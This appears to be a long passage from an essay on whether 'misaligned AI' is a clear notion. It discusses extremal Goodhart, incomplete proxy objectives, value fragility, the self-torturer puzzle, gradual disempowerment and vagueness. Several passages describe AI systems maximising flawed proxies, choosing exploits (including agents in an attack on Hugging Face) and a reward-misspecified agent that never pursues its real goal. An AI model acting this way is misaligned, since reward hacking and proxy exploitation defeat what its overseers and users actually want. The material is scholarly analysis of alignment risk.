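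Suppose wealth depends on the sum of intelligence and conscientiousness, each measured in standard deviations above average. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical distance from the average.) If ten people are 4 above average in intelligence, the most conscientious of them will be about 1.5 above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5.5. Several hundred people will be 3 above average in intelligence, and the most conscientious of them will be about 3 above average in conscientiousness too, for a total of 6. The richest person is therefore likely to be very intelligent but not the most intelligent, because there are many more people slightly below the top than at it.

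*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks something similar happens to moral views. People develop their views from the same ordinary cases, so nearly everyone agrees that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is right. But he suggests that if these views were taken to extremes, a utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and a religious believer would have everyone sing praises in giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares the views to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite sides of the map.

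### The best of a million options

The tennis comparison describes a milder problem than the heroin one. The fastest server is still an excellent tennis player, but the rats on heroin are no use at all to the believer.

Suppose an AI system maximises one measure, and a second measure captures what people value. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The system examines a million options and picks the best by its own measure. On average, that option is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean on the first measure and 0.9 times as far above, or about 4.4, on the second. The best option by the second measure would average about 4.9 on it, so the system's choice falls about half a standard deviation short. Only about six of the million options would score higher than 4.4 on the second measure.

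Imperfect correlation alone doesn't turn a slight error into a disaster, even when the search is larger. The best of a billion options would score about 6.1 on the first measure and 5.5 on the second. The gap grows a little, but people still do better than with a smaller search. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the best of a million options would score 2.4 on the second measure, which puts it in the top 1 per cent.

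A disaster requires the correlation to break down where the system is searching. Suppose a hundred of the million options are exploits, which score 6 on the first measure and minus 10 on the second. They are so rare that the correlation over all million options is still about 0.89. A tester who tried 1,000 options at random would have a 90 per cent chance of finding no exploits. A weak system that considered only those 1,000 would probably choose well, scoring about 2.9 on what people value. A system that considered all million would almost certainly choose an exploit. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents resorted to an exploit, loosely fits this pattern.

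Carlsmith states the general argument, known as extremal Goodhart. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.) Two sets of values may agree over a limited range of options, but extreme optimisation searches a far larger range, where the agreement may fail. Ranking best by the slightly wrong values is then no evidence that an outcome is good by the right ones, and we should expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is worthless. Carlsmith notes that the argument isn't airtight, because it needs an account of when and why the agreement fails.

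### What an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, supply one such account, based on limited resources. In their model:

1. The state of the world consists of L attributes, and a human's utility rises with every one of them.
2. A constraint limits which states are possible, and every attribute uses up some of the room it allows. At the limit, more of one thing means less of another.
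3. Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
4. The human gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one. The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores is at its minimum. If an ignored attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase its score, so the state wouldn't be final.

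Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the result may not be bad, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Provided that an ignored attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, however low. This holds exactly when pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns tend to produce this condition, because each further gain in the proxy is then worth less and takes more away from everything else.

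They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only ad revenue and engagement in the proxy. The figures below are invented to fit this set-up, assuming none of the four can fall below zero.

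| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first and then does harm, though the proxy rises throughout. The harm is modest because diversity and well-being can't go below zero, and a slightly different weighting would turn it into a net gain. If ad revenue and engagement counted one and a half times as much as the other two, the final state would score 21.2 and the starting state 17. A miss is clear only if losing the ignored attribute outweighs the gains under any reasonable weighting.

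Whether such a loss is possible also depends on how values combine. In the three-value example, a future with 100 for welfare, 100 for absence of suffering and 0 for autonomy scores between 60 and 80, a clear hit. Multiplying the marks instead of averaging them would make the same future worthless. Yudkowsky assumes something closer to multiplication in his examples, where a future without boredom or consciousness loses nearly all its value however well it does otherwise.

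Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that some remedies work, on the further assumption that utility and the constraint are smooth and suitably curved:

- If the robot keeps every ignored attribute constant, each gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. The difficulty is getting a robot to leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down.
- If the human can replace the proxy at regular intervals, the robot can keep improving the world. The proxy must contain the attributes that matter most at that moment, relative to the resources they use. The robot must also work slowly enough for the human to react, must not block the changes, and must not waste resources. Without this last condition, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.
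- If both remedies are in place, the process converges on the best possible state.

In the example, the second remedy would stop the robot at the midway point, where all four attributes matter equally. People may not know exactly how much they care about each, so the right moment to stop may be vague. But stopping a little late, when ad revenue and engagement have reached 6 and the others have fallen to 3.7, still gives a utility of about 19.5. Vagueness about when to stop does little harm in this case, whereas never stopping leaves people worse off than when they started.

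### Grace's doubts about small differences

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that a future without boredom might be terrible but doubts that this tells us much about small errors, because Yudkowsky's examples remove one value entirely. By the same reasoning, she says, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. Yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. A person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A system that learned values from a lot of data would be more likely to end up with a slightly different idea of justice, or to weigh satisfaction slightly too heavily against joy.

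The comparison with faces fits programs that generate typical faces, which keeps them close to the photographs they learned from. But searching for the image that scores highest on a face detector can end in a pattern that nobody would recognise. Grace's point is strongest for systems that behave like the face generator, and she thinks that many will. A system can reliably push towards a goal without maximising anything, and businesses have reason to prefer one that does its job predictably. She also allows that training might produce a system that hides quite different goals, in which case the error wouldn't be small.

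Grace says she can't describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs one for a simple artificial environment. The environment has a terminal goal, which is valuable in itself, and an instrumental goal, which is valuable only as a step towards it. Reaching the terminal goal brings a large reward, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an unrewarding state. If the designers mistakenly attach even a small reward to the instrumental goal, the agent can get more reward on average by staying there forever, like a student who gets a small bonus for each day in the library and so never sits the exam. The example was designed to go wrong, so it shows that slight errors can be severe, not that they usually are.

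Grace's other objection is that "human values" is a region, not a point. People would probably still differ somewhat after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how her reflection went. A future shaped by an AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse for you, on average, than one shaped by some other person. We therefore need to know how close to human values is close enough, and Grace says nobody knows.

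### Whether people would be disastrous for one another

Carlsmith uses the same observation against the argument for fragility. Extremal Goodhart, the claim that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values produces a worthless outcome, applies to people as well as AI, and other people's values are slightly wrong by your standards. Some of Carlsmith's friends would happily repeat a perfect experience forever or live in a machine that simulates a good life. Yudkowsky's examples imply that these friends, given enough power, would destroy nearly everything of value. They would be "paperclippers" to Carlsmith, after the imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

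The divisions can be much finer than that. Two utilitarians might agree that only pleasure matters but differ slightly about which state of mind is the most pleasant. Each would then fill the universe with something the other considers nearly worthless. Carlsmith imagines someone who follows this logic until she trusts only herself, and then only her present self, because reading a book might change her values.

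Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he thinks a great many people would do far better than paperclips. But avoiding it requires an extra premise, such as the claim that human values converge on reflection, which he calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* leaves out the premise and treats the conclusion as a danger in its own right. A utilitarian and a Christian may work together against poverty today, but if AI gave either of them enough power, the resulting future might be a catastrophe to the other. The page's main counterargument is that, for all we know, people would largely agree after enough reflection.

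A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that population growth also fills the world with people whose values differ from ours, and that hardly anyone thinks we would be better off with 800 million people than with eight billion. But the people added by population growth don't gain the power to rearrange galaxies. Carlsmith thinks people manage to live together partly through "not having to find out" what each of them would do as an all-powerful dictator. On this view, the danger comes as much from the concentration of power as from the difference in values. Spreading power among several AI systems wouldn't be enough, though, if all of them were indifferent to people.

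This leaves the defender of fragility with a choice. If small differences in values are always disastrous under extreme optimisation, then "misaligned" applies to any powerful agent other than oneself, and the problem is not specific to AI. If some differences are small enough to be harmless, then an AI system's errors might be among them, and we have to examine each error to find out.

### How narrow the set of very good futures is

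In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the value of the best possible future people would achieve if they avoided catastrophe but made no special effort to find the best outcome. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They define these amounts by gambles, so the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50-50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than getting the other future for certain.

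Their test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody, with no war and little animal suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future could lose most of its potential value through a single flaw that its inhabitants might never notice:

- It might be too small. A galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times more valuable than a single solar system.
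- It might mistreat digital minds, or give them so many votes that human values disappear.
- It might act on the wrong theory of well-being. Today, giving people money, health or education helps them whether well-being consists of pleasant experience, of getting what one wants, or of goods such as knowledge and friendship. A civilisation that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between these theories, and might fill the world with blissful machines that know nothing and love nobody.

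*Better Futures* suggests treating the value of the future as the product of many factors. If a future scores 90 per cent on each of ten factors, its total value is about 35 per cent of the maximum, so it isn't even mostly great. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that multiplying factors between zero and one can never give a negative value, although a future full of suffering would be worse than nothing.

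Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. It implies that people should turn down many wonderful-sounding futures, even if guaranteed, for a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction. Someone who finds this absurd may reject their way of measuring value, their factors, or both. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns against taking "a tiny fraction of the best" to mean "barren". Our world without any harm or pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, but it would still be a very good place to live.

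His warning matters for the value target. If a hit has to be near the best, extreme possibilities remove most of the clear hits. The blissful machines are close to ideal if only pleasant experience matters and close to worthless if knowledge and friendship matter too. A civilisation of thinkers and friends might be an enormous waste on the first view and splendid on the second. Both views are reasonable ways to make "human values" precise, so each future is borderline. The clear misses remain, because a universe of paperclips fails on both views, as does one in which AI has killed everyone and put nothing in their place.

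If a future only has to be good to count as a hit, the common-sense utopia is a clear hit on most of these views, although it may not be the best future on any of them. Some people would still object to it on religious or environmental grounds. Under this lower standard, the word "misaligned" also separates some agents from others. Many people could meet the standard if they had great power and used it with reasonable restraint, and so could an AI system with slightly odd ideas about justice, but a system that maximised paperclips could not. Nearly all of these people and systems would fail the near-best standard.

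## Whether many harmless steps can add up to a clear miss

An AI system that maximised paperclips would go straight to a clear miss. People could also reach one gradually, by accepting many small losses in exchange for things they want. They might all agree afterwards that the result was a miss, but be unable to say which step was the mistake. Philosophers study this problem through a puzzle about a man who tortures himself for money.

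### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn published the puzzle in 1990, and *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) reprints it. A man agrees to wear a device that runs electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little between neighbouring settings that he can't feel the difference. At the start of each week he can try out different settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then either leave it alone or advance it by one setting, for which he gets 10,000 dollars. He can never turn it back. He reasons as follows:

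1. Setting 1 feels the same as setting 0 and pays 10,000 dollars, so he advances.
2. At every later setting the comparison is the same. The next one feels no worse and pays another 10,000 dollars, so he advances again.
3. At setting 1,000 he has 10 million dollars. He is also in so much pain that, as White (2017) explains, he would give back all the money to have the device off.

Every choice looked right when he made it, but he ended up worse off than when he started. Quinn thinks most people are in a similar position, since they like to eat but also care about their appearance.

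One response is that the steps aren't harmless. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of *Paradox Lost*, argues that pain can grow by an amount too small to notice, and that such a harm can outweigh a benefit one does notice. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, by Tenenbaum and Raffman, reports a way to find these hidden differences, suggested by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. Suppose the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and the next 96 per cent. The frequencies must change somewhere between the first setting and the last, and each change is evidence that the pain differs.

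Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that he may care only about how he feels at the time. They also point out that a similar puzzle arises without any hidden difference in pain. Suppose each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer. A smoker who thinks the first cigarette is worth the risk faces the same trade-off with the next one. If the chance were one in a thousand per cigarette, smoking a thousand would carry a chance of about 63 per cent. They argue that, under the standard theory of rational choice, such a person must either always smoke or never smoke. Yet it seems sensible to smoke a few cigarettes and then give up.

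### Projects that survive any single lapse

Tenenbaum and Raffman think that the standard theory goes wrong by judging each choice separately. Their main example is writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article on a Sunday afternoon won't stop you from finishing, and the same is true of any other afternoon, but if you always give in, you won't finish. They call this a vague project, meaning one with no definite moment of completion. Having such a project requires you to do enough work over the whole period to finish. It also permits you to work on the book at each moment, even if you would rather do something else and that particular hour won't determine whether you finish. You can therefore break the requirement without any single irrational act, which they call "top-down irrationality".

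The self-torturer has two such projects, to live a life relatively free of pain and to make enough money. He may stop for the sake of the first, but he must not stop too soon to achieve the second. He is rational if he stops at any point where both projects succeed, and he did not have to refuse any particular turn.

This also explains why the same trade can be sensible on its own. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as one of the middle settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain worse by an amount he can't feel. He should surely take it. But a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgot his earlier turns and expected no later ones, would end up in agony by making choices like Barry's. A safety reviewer who compares each new version of an AI system only with the previous one is in much the same position as the amnesiac.

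*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) doubts that avoiding pain is a vague project. The less pain, the better, and people don't aim for some blurry level of "sufficiently little". Likewise, an author wants a better book, not just one that is good enough. On this view, every turn of the dial does some harm, and the man's mistake is to treat a small harm as none.

### A reply from the ordinary sorites

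Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that the standard theory doesn't need replacing, because the puzzle is a sorites in which someone has to act. He starts with Richard Tuck's example of a shepherd who wants to build a cairn (a heap of stones that marks a path) by nightfall. One stone never makes the difference between a cairn and a few loose stones, so the shepherd can keep putting off fetching the next one until it is evening and he has no cairn.

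Elson then puts numbers on the example. A cairn needs 15 stones and is worth 200 units to the shepherd. Each stone takes half an hour to move, which loses him leisure worth 4 units, and there are ten hours of daylight. He should rest for two and a half hours and then work until dark, which leaves him with 140 units. The delay that leaves him time for only 14 stones matters. When "cairn" is vague, some delay still matters, but it is indeterminate or unknowable which one. So the standard theory never implied that he should wait all day, and only seemed to because he assumed tolerance.

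Elson treats the self-torturer in the same way, but assumes that each turn hurts slightly more. In his model, the money from each turn brings 5 units of benefit, while the harm from the pain grows by about a third with every turn. The table gives rounded results.

| Setting | Benefit of the money | Cost of the pain | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 4 | 21 |
| 10 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 11 | 55 | 23 | 32 |
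| 15 | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| 16 | 80 | 97 | -17 |

With these figures, he should stop at 10. Real preferences are less exact, so there is a borderline range of best settings instead of a single one, and he should stop somewhere in that range. If he stops outside it, he definitely could have done better.

Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, defends Quinn against this reply. In the paradox of the heap, our main reason to accept a step in the middle of the series is tolerance, which we can reject, but in Quinn's puzzle we can check each step on its own. Setting 701 feels the same as setting 700 and pays 10,000 dollars more, so advancing is better, whatever we think about vagueness. Asgeirsson adds that Elson has to call it irrational to prefer setting 1,000 to setting 999, although the man can't feel the difference and would be 10,000 dollars richer at 1,000.

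This defence assumes that the man can't feel the differences and that what he can't feel doesn't harm him. Elson sets the first assumption aside, and *Paradox Lost* denies the second. If each turn hurts slightly, checking a step means weighing a small pain against a sum of money, and there may be no exact point at which the pain starts to outweigh the money. Most of the losses people might accept from AI are perceptible, like the steps from F0 to F1000, so Elson's version of the puzzle fits AI better than Quinn's. In practice, Elson also largely agrees with Tenenbaum and Raffman, since all three tell the man to stop somewhere in the middle and leave the exact place to him.

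### Why nobody meets the line

If a hit turns into a miss at one particular step, it is strange that every step looks harmless up close. Graff (2000) notes in *Shifting Sands* that arbitrariness in which step makes the difference can't alone explain this. If you keep tugging someone's ear, one of the tugs will make her angry, and it may be arbitrary which. But nobody is tempted to conclude that one more tug never makes anyone angry.

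Graff, who later wrote as Delia Graff Fara, thinks the explanation lies in people's purposes. If Smith wants coffee to wake him up, it seems that whenever an amount is enough, one grain less is enough too. If he wants to tip a finely calibrated balance that holds twenty coins, one grain can make the difference. On her theory, vague words also depend on the speaker's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a sharp boundary that keeps moving as those interests change, so the speaker never encounters it. Someone who compares F412 with F413 finds them alike enough to treat the same, so the line isn't between them at that moment. When she goes on to compare F413 with F414, the line moves so that it isn't between those two either.

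In Raffman's related account, the context shifts slightly each time a speaker applies the word. Someone going down the row therefore uses slightly different standards as she goes, and tolerance seems true only because she doesn't notice the change.

Stanley (2003), in *Context, interest relativity and the sorites*, criticises both accounts. A speaker can point along the row of futures and say "that is a miss, and so is that, and so is that". She uses the word "miss" only once, so it is hard to see how its content could change from one future to the next. He also doubts that vague words stand for properties that depend on our interests, since a heap in an empty yard seems to be a heap whatever anyone's interests are.

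Even if Graff and Raffman are wrong about meaning, they may be right about psychology. Closely comparing two neighbours in the series makes them seem the same, so it is a poor way to find out how far the series has moved from its start. A person who compares F0 with F300 will notice far more change than one who has approved all three hundred steps in turn.

### Delegating one more decision

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that people could lose control of their future in this way, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, who then had wages to spend, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so they could not ignore them forever. As AI systems take over this work, people are needed less and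 lose influence. Losses in one area also speed up losses in the others. For example, companies that employ few people could use their wealth to shape laws in ways that make it easier to replace more people. Eventually, people might be unable to reverse the process.

Each step in handing decisions to AI can look acceptable. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve small loans. Customers get answers faster, the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff did, and a manager can still overrule it. The bank then extends the system to larger loans. Some years later, the managers who knew how to overrule it have retired, and replacing them doesn't seem worth the cost. A bank that refused at any stage would have lost customers to competitors without changing the overall result.

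The self-torturer controls his own dial, so he can decide to stop at setting 25. With delegation to AI, thousands of companies and governments each turn the dial slightly, and none of them can decide that everyone will stop there. *What's a rational self-torturer to do?* (Portmore 2012) gives a collective version of Quinn's puzzle, in which exempting one more citizen from emissions cuts always looks better, although cuts by everyone are better than cuts by nobody. Delegation to AI may be harder still to stop, because each step can weaken people's ability to refuse the next one, whereas the self-torturer is as free to refuse at setting 900 as at setting 1.

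An obvious and serious objection to Kulveit and his co-authors is that AI systems aligned with their users would warn people who were about to lose their influence, and could help them prevent it. Such warnings would make the worst outcome less likely. But an honest AI adviser would also tell each bank that refusing on its own would change nothing. Advice solves the problem only if it leads to an agreement that binds competitors too, and such agreements are easier to reach while governments still need their citizens.

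Another reply is that people can lose their jobs without losing their influence. Pensioners and shareholders don't work, but they own property and vote, and governments listen to them. However, their rights depend on human judges, police and officials. Nobody knows whether those rights would be as secure if AI systems did most of that work.

The final state is a clear miss if people end up poor and powerless, but harder to classify if they are comfortable and no longer decide anything. The weightings in the three-value example made a future with full marks for welfare and absence of suffering, but none for autonomy, a clear hit, and some people would reject them for that reason. Still, comfort that depends on institutions nobody can influence may not last.

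In this case, each AI system may do what its user wants, and the bank's system makes good loans. It seems wrong to call any one of them misaligned, although together they lead to a miss. This fits well with Tenenbaum and Raffman's idea that a pattern can fail when none of its parts does. An auditor who checks the systems one at a time could correctly pass every one and still not notice their combined effect.

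### Drawing a line where none is required

Asgeirsson explains that Quinn advised choosing a stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even if moving it later would suit the man better. Suppose he chooses 25. Nothing makes 25 better than 24 or 26, but he has to stop somewhere, and an arbitrary choice within the acceptable range is far better than no choice. Elson compares him to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Duncan MacIntosh suggests picking a number at random from the safe region.

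Even if the exact line is arbitrary, some places to draw it are better than others. In Elson's model, stopping five turns too early loses 12 units, while stopping five turns too late loses 31. When harm grows faster than benefit, as it does there, it makes sense to draw the line towards the early end of the doubtful range.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object to binding plans. If the man plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26 instead, he has more money and a level of pain he still accepts, so it is hard to say what he did wrong. Michael Bratman answers that someone who abandons the plan should expect to go all the way to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason why a rational person would go that far, since he knows that setting is unacceptable. But they grant that he shouldn't change the plan if the only alternative really is to go to the last setting.

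So the dispute is partly about what a particular agent will do. One clear-headed man might stop at 26, but we can be much less sure that a company with competitors and investors would, and the people who drew the line may have left by the time someone wants to move it. Asgeirsson similarly argues that respectable slippery slope arguments predict what people are likely to do next, and don't rely on vagueness alone.

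"One more step makes no difference" is a bad reason to move a line, even when it is true, because it applies equally at 26, 27 and every later setting. Anyone who accepts it once has no ground for refusing it the next time. A reason based on a new fact, such as a discovery that the device is less harmful than people thought, doesn't recur at every setting.

An exact line still separates cases that are almost the same. Asgeirsson describes Timothy Endicott's example of identical defendants whom the law must prosecute "within a reasonable time". Somewhere in the borderline region, a court will try one of them and release another whose case is almost the same. A fixed limit of 180 days would move the problem to day 181, though everyone would at least know the limit. Endicott adds that a precise rule can also be arbitrary if it no longer reflects the reasons for having the law. A limit that suits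 a simple theft may be absurd for a complicated fraud.

AI developers have published lines of this sort in their safety policies, which call for stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined the "severe harm" it was meant to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. This definition settles many cases, but "thousands" still has borderline cases, and so does the question of how much a model must contribute to the harm. A numerical test would be more precise, but if a developer required extra safeguards for any model that answered at least 250 of 500 questions about making weapons, a model that answered 249 would avoid them despite being practically as dangerous. The developer could make the jump smaller by adding some safeguards at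 200 questions and more at 250, but it would then have to justify two thresholds.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities at least every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one set of tests three days late and judged that the delay had posed minimal risk. At the same time, it published a revised policy that lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

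Anthropic was probably right about the three days. But the same reasoning would apply to the next three, and thirty such delays add up to another three months. Its reason for the longer interval was better, because it concerned the quality of the tests, which extra time improves only up to a point. The new interval is still as arbitrary as the old one, and a dangerous capability could go unnoticed for up to three months longer. How much that matters depends on how quickly models improve, which calendar months don't measure. To avoid drifting, a developer can compare each proposed line with the first one it published, as well as with the one it would replace.

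## How much indeterminacy would empty the notion of misalignment

A developer's published line can be arbitrary and still useful, provided that some models fall clearly on one side of it. Similarly, "misaligned" can be vague and still useful, provided that some outcomes are clear misses. Supervaluationists call each acceptable way of making a vague word precise an admissible sharpening. On their account, an outcome is clearly misaligned if it counts as misaligned on every admissible sharpening, so the word would have no clear cases if human values were so indeterminate that no outcome met this condition.

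A sharpening of "human values" is a way of making the phrase precise. An outcome is a clear miss if it conflicts with human values on every admissible sharpening, a clear hit if it fits them on every one, and borderline otherwise. Admitting another sharpening can turn a clear case into a borderline one, but never the reverse. "Misaligned" is too indeterminate for a given purpose when the outcomes at issue aren't clear misses.

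Whether the notion of misalignment is useful depends on which futures a choice involves, not on how many futures are borderline. If only F390 to F410 are borderline, about 2 per cent of the row, the word "misaligned" still doesn't help a company choosing among systems that would all bring about futures in that range. If everything from F10 to F990 is borderline, about 98 per cent of the row, a government deciding whether to ban a system that would bring about F1000 still gets a definite answer.

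To show that the notion of misalignment is empty, a sceptic has to produce, for each outcome people worry about, an admissible sharpening of "human values" on which that outcome counts as aligned. Pointing to many unclear cases isn't enough.

### Widening the weights

In the three-value example, no weight could be more than 0.4. The table shows how the scores change if that limit rises. It adds a future in which AI keeps everyone alive in constant torment, which scores zero on all three values.

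| Outcome (welfare, autonomy, absence of suffering) | No weight above 0.4 | No weight above 0.5 | Any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 75, 70) | 74 to 76, clear hit | 72.5 to 77.5, clear hit | 70 to 80, clear hit |
| (90, 20, 50) | 46 to 60, borderline | 35 to 70, borderline | 20 to 90, borderline |
| Extinction: (0, 0, 100) | 20 to 40, clear miss | 0 to 50, borderline | 0 to 100, borderline |
| Torment: (0, 0, 0) | 0, clear miss | 0, clear miss | 0, clear miss |

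Extinction stops being a clear miss when the limit reaches 0.5. A good reason to keep the limit below 0.5 is that any weighting that makes extinction acceptable also makes it acceptable to painlessly kill the happy hermit.

Torment remains a clear miss even if any weighting of the values is allowed. An outcome that scores below 50 on each value averages below 50 under any weighting, so disagreement about weights cannot make it a hit. Such cases can become unclear only if something other than the weights varies.

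### From a few borderline cases to no clear ones

Most everyday words have some borderline cases and plenty of clear ones. If "misaligned" is like them, an auditor can pass A0 and fail A1000, and somebody has to decide about the systems in between.

A worse possibility is that there are clear misses but no clear hits. Suppose the pass mark is also unsettled, so that some admissible sharpenings require a score of 50 and others require 80. The outcome (80, 75, 70) is then borderline, since it passes the lower mark but scores at most 76 on the original weights, while extinction and torment miss on either standard. The same thing happens if a hit has to be close to the best possible future. An auditor can then fail some systems but can't certify any as aligned. This matters more to a company that wants to advertise its system as "aligned with human values" than to people trying to prevent disasters,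 who can recognise a clear failure without a settled idea of success, just as a doctor can recognise a dying patient without a settled idea of perfect health.

Next, suppose the pass mark could be anything from 0 to 100. Torment passes on the lowest standard and every imperfect outcome fails on the highest, so no imperfect outcome is a clear hit or a clear miss. We can then only compare outcomes. The scores haven't changed, so on the original weights torment is still worse than extinction, which is still worse than (80, 75, 70).

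We can often judge an AI system by comparison, because one alternative to running it is usually to leave it switched off. Suppose the present world scores 50 for welfare, 50 for autonomy and 40 for absence of suffering. Extinction is worse than this on every weighting that gives absence of suffering less than about 0.45, which includes all the original ones. A developer who knows this has enough reason not to switch on A1000, even if it is indeterminate which outcomes are acceptable. But comparisons alone can't show that the best of several terrible options is unacceptable.

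At the extreme, indeterminacy leaves no clear cases and no settled comparisons. Two sharpenings in S are enough for this, if one is the mirror image of the other, ranking all outcomes in the opposite order and swapping the hits with the misses. If both are admissible, every outcome is a hit on one and a miss on the other, and no outcome is better than another on both. Whether indeterminacy could empty the notion of misalignment in this way depends on whether a mirror image of human values could be admissible.

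### What behaviour can't show about preferences

One mathematical result seems to allow the mirror images. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an AI system that watches a person to work out what she wants. Since people make mistakes, the system has to infer both her reward function, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and her planner, which is the way she turns her wants into actions, biases included. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if that planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what she does.

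They prove that any reward function can be part of such an explanation. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs her actual behaviour.

Suppose she pulls her hand away from a hot stove, and does similarly ordinary things for the rest of her life. All of these explanations fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner would make her act this way whatever she wanted.
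- She wants to perform exactly the actions that she performs, and always does what she wants most.
- She wants to avoid exactly the actions that she performs, and always does what she wants least.
- She wants the opposite of what we would naturally suppose, such as to be burned, and her planner makes her act against her wants wherever we would have said she was acting on them.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows what she would do in every situation. The uncertainty could also lead the system to serve her badly. Drawing on work by Tom Everitt and others, they show that whatever the system does on her behalf, some reward function it can't rule out gives it a loss of at least half the worst possible loss.

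Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists often do, fails here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The explanations on which she wants nothing, or wants exactly what she does, need little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to include her biases, so it is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and don't prove it. In one experiment on bias, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation on which she wants to be burned is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only adds a minus sign to both parts.

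If all these explanations were admissible, S would contain mirror images and nothing would be a clear miss. But the theorem concerns what behaviour and simplicity alone can establish, and an admissible sharpening must also respect the accepted connections between words. For example, anyone who understands "want" takes snatching your hand from a hot stove as evidence that you don't want to be burned.

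Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few simple ones, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

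Modest assumptions rule out the four explanations of the woman at the stove. Suppose that people want some things, sometimes fail to get them, and usually choose sensibly when the situation is familiar and the stakes are high. Then the woman can't want nothing, and she can't always act perfectly on her wants or consistently work against them.

These assumptions don't settle everything about what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, given the odds, that he doesn't have the winning hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, given his confidence, that he does have it. In this situation the two wants are exact opposites, and both fit what she did. Watching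 how she plays when she knows Bob's cards could reveal more, but interpreting that behaviour takes assumptions too.

Those assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and another in which some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. So some wants may be indeterminate even when observers know all of a person's behaviour. But the disagreement is among explanations that a sensible observer might give, and none of those implies that people in general want to be burned.

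### Which idealised self counts

Many people would say that human values are what people would want if they corrected their mistakes, rather than what they want now. Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolating people's wishes is one example. Carlsmith asks which corrections count, and finds no good way to choose.

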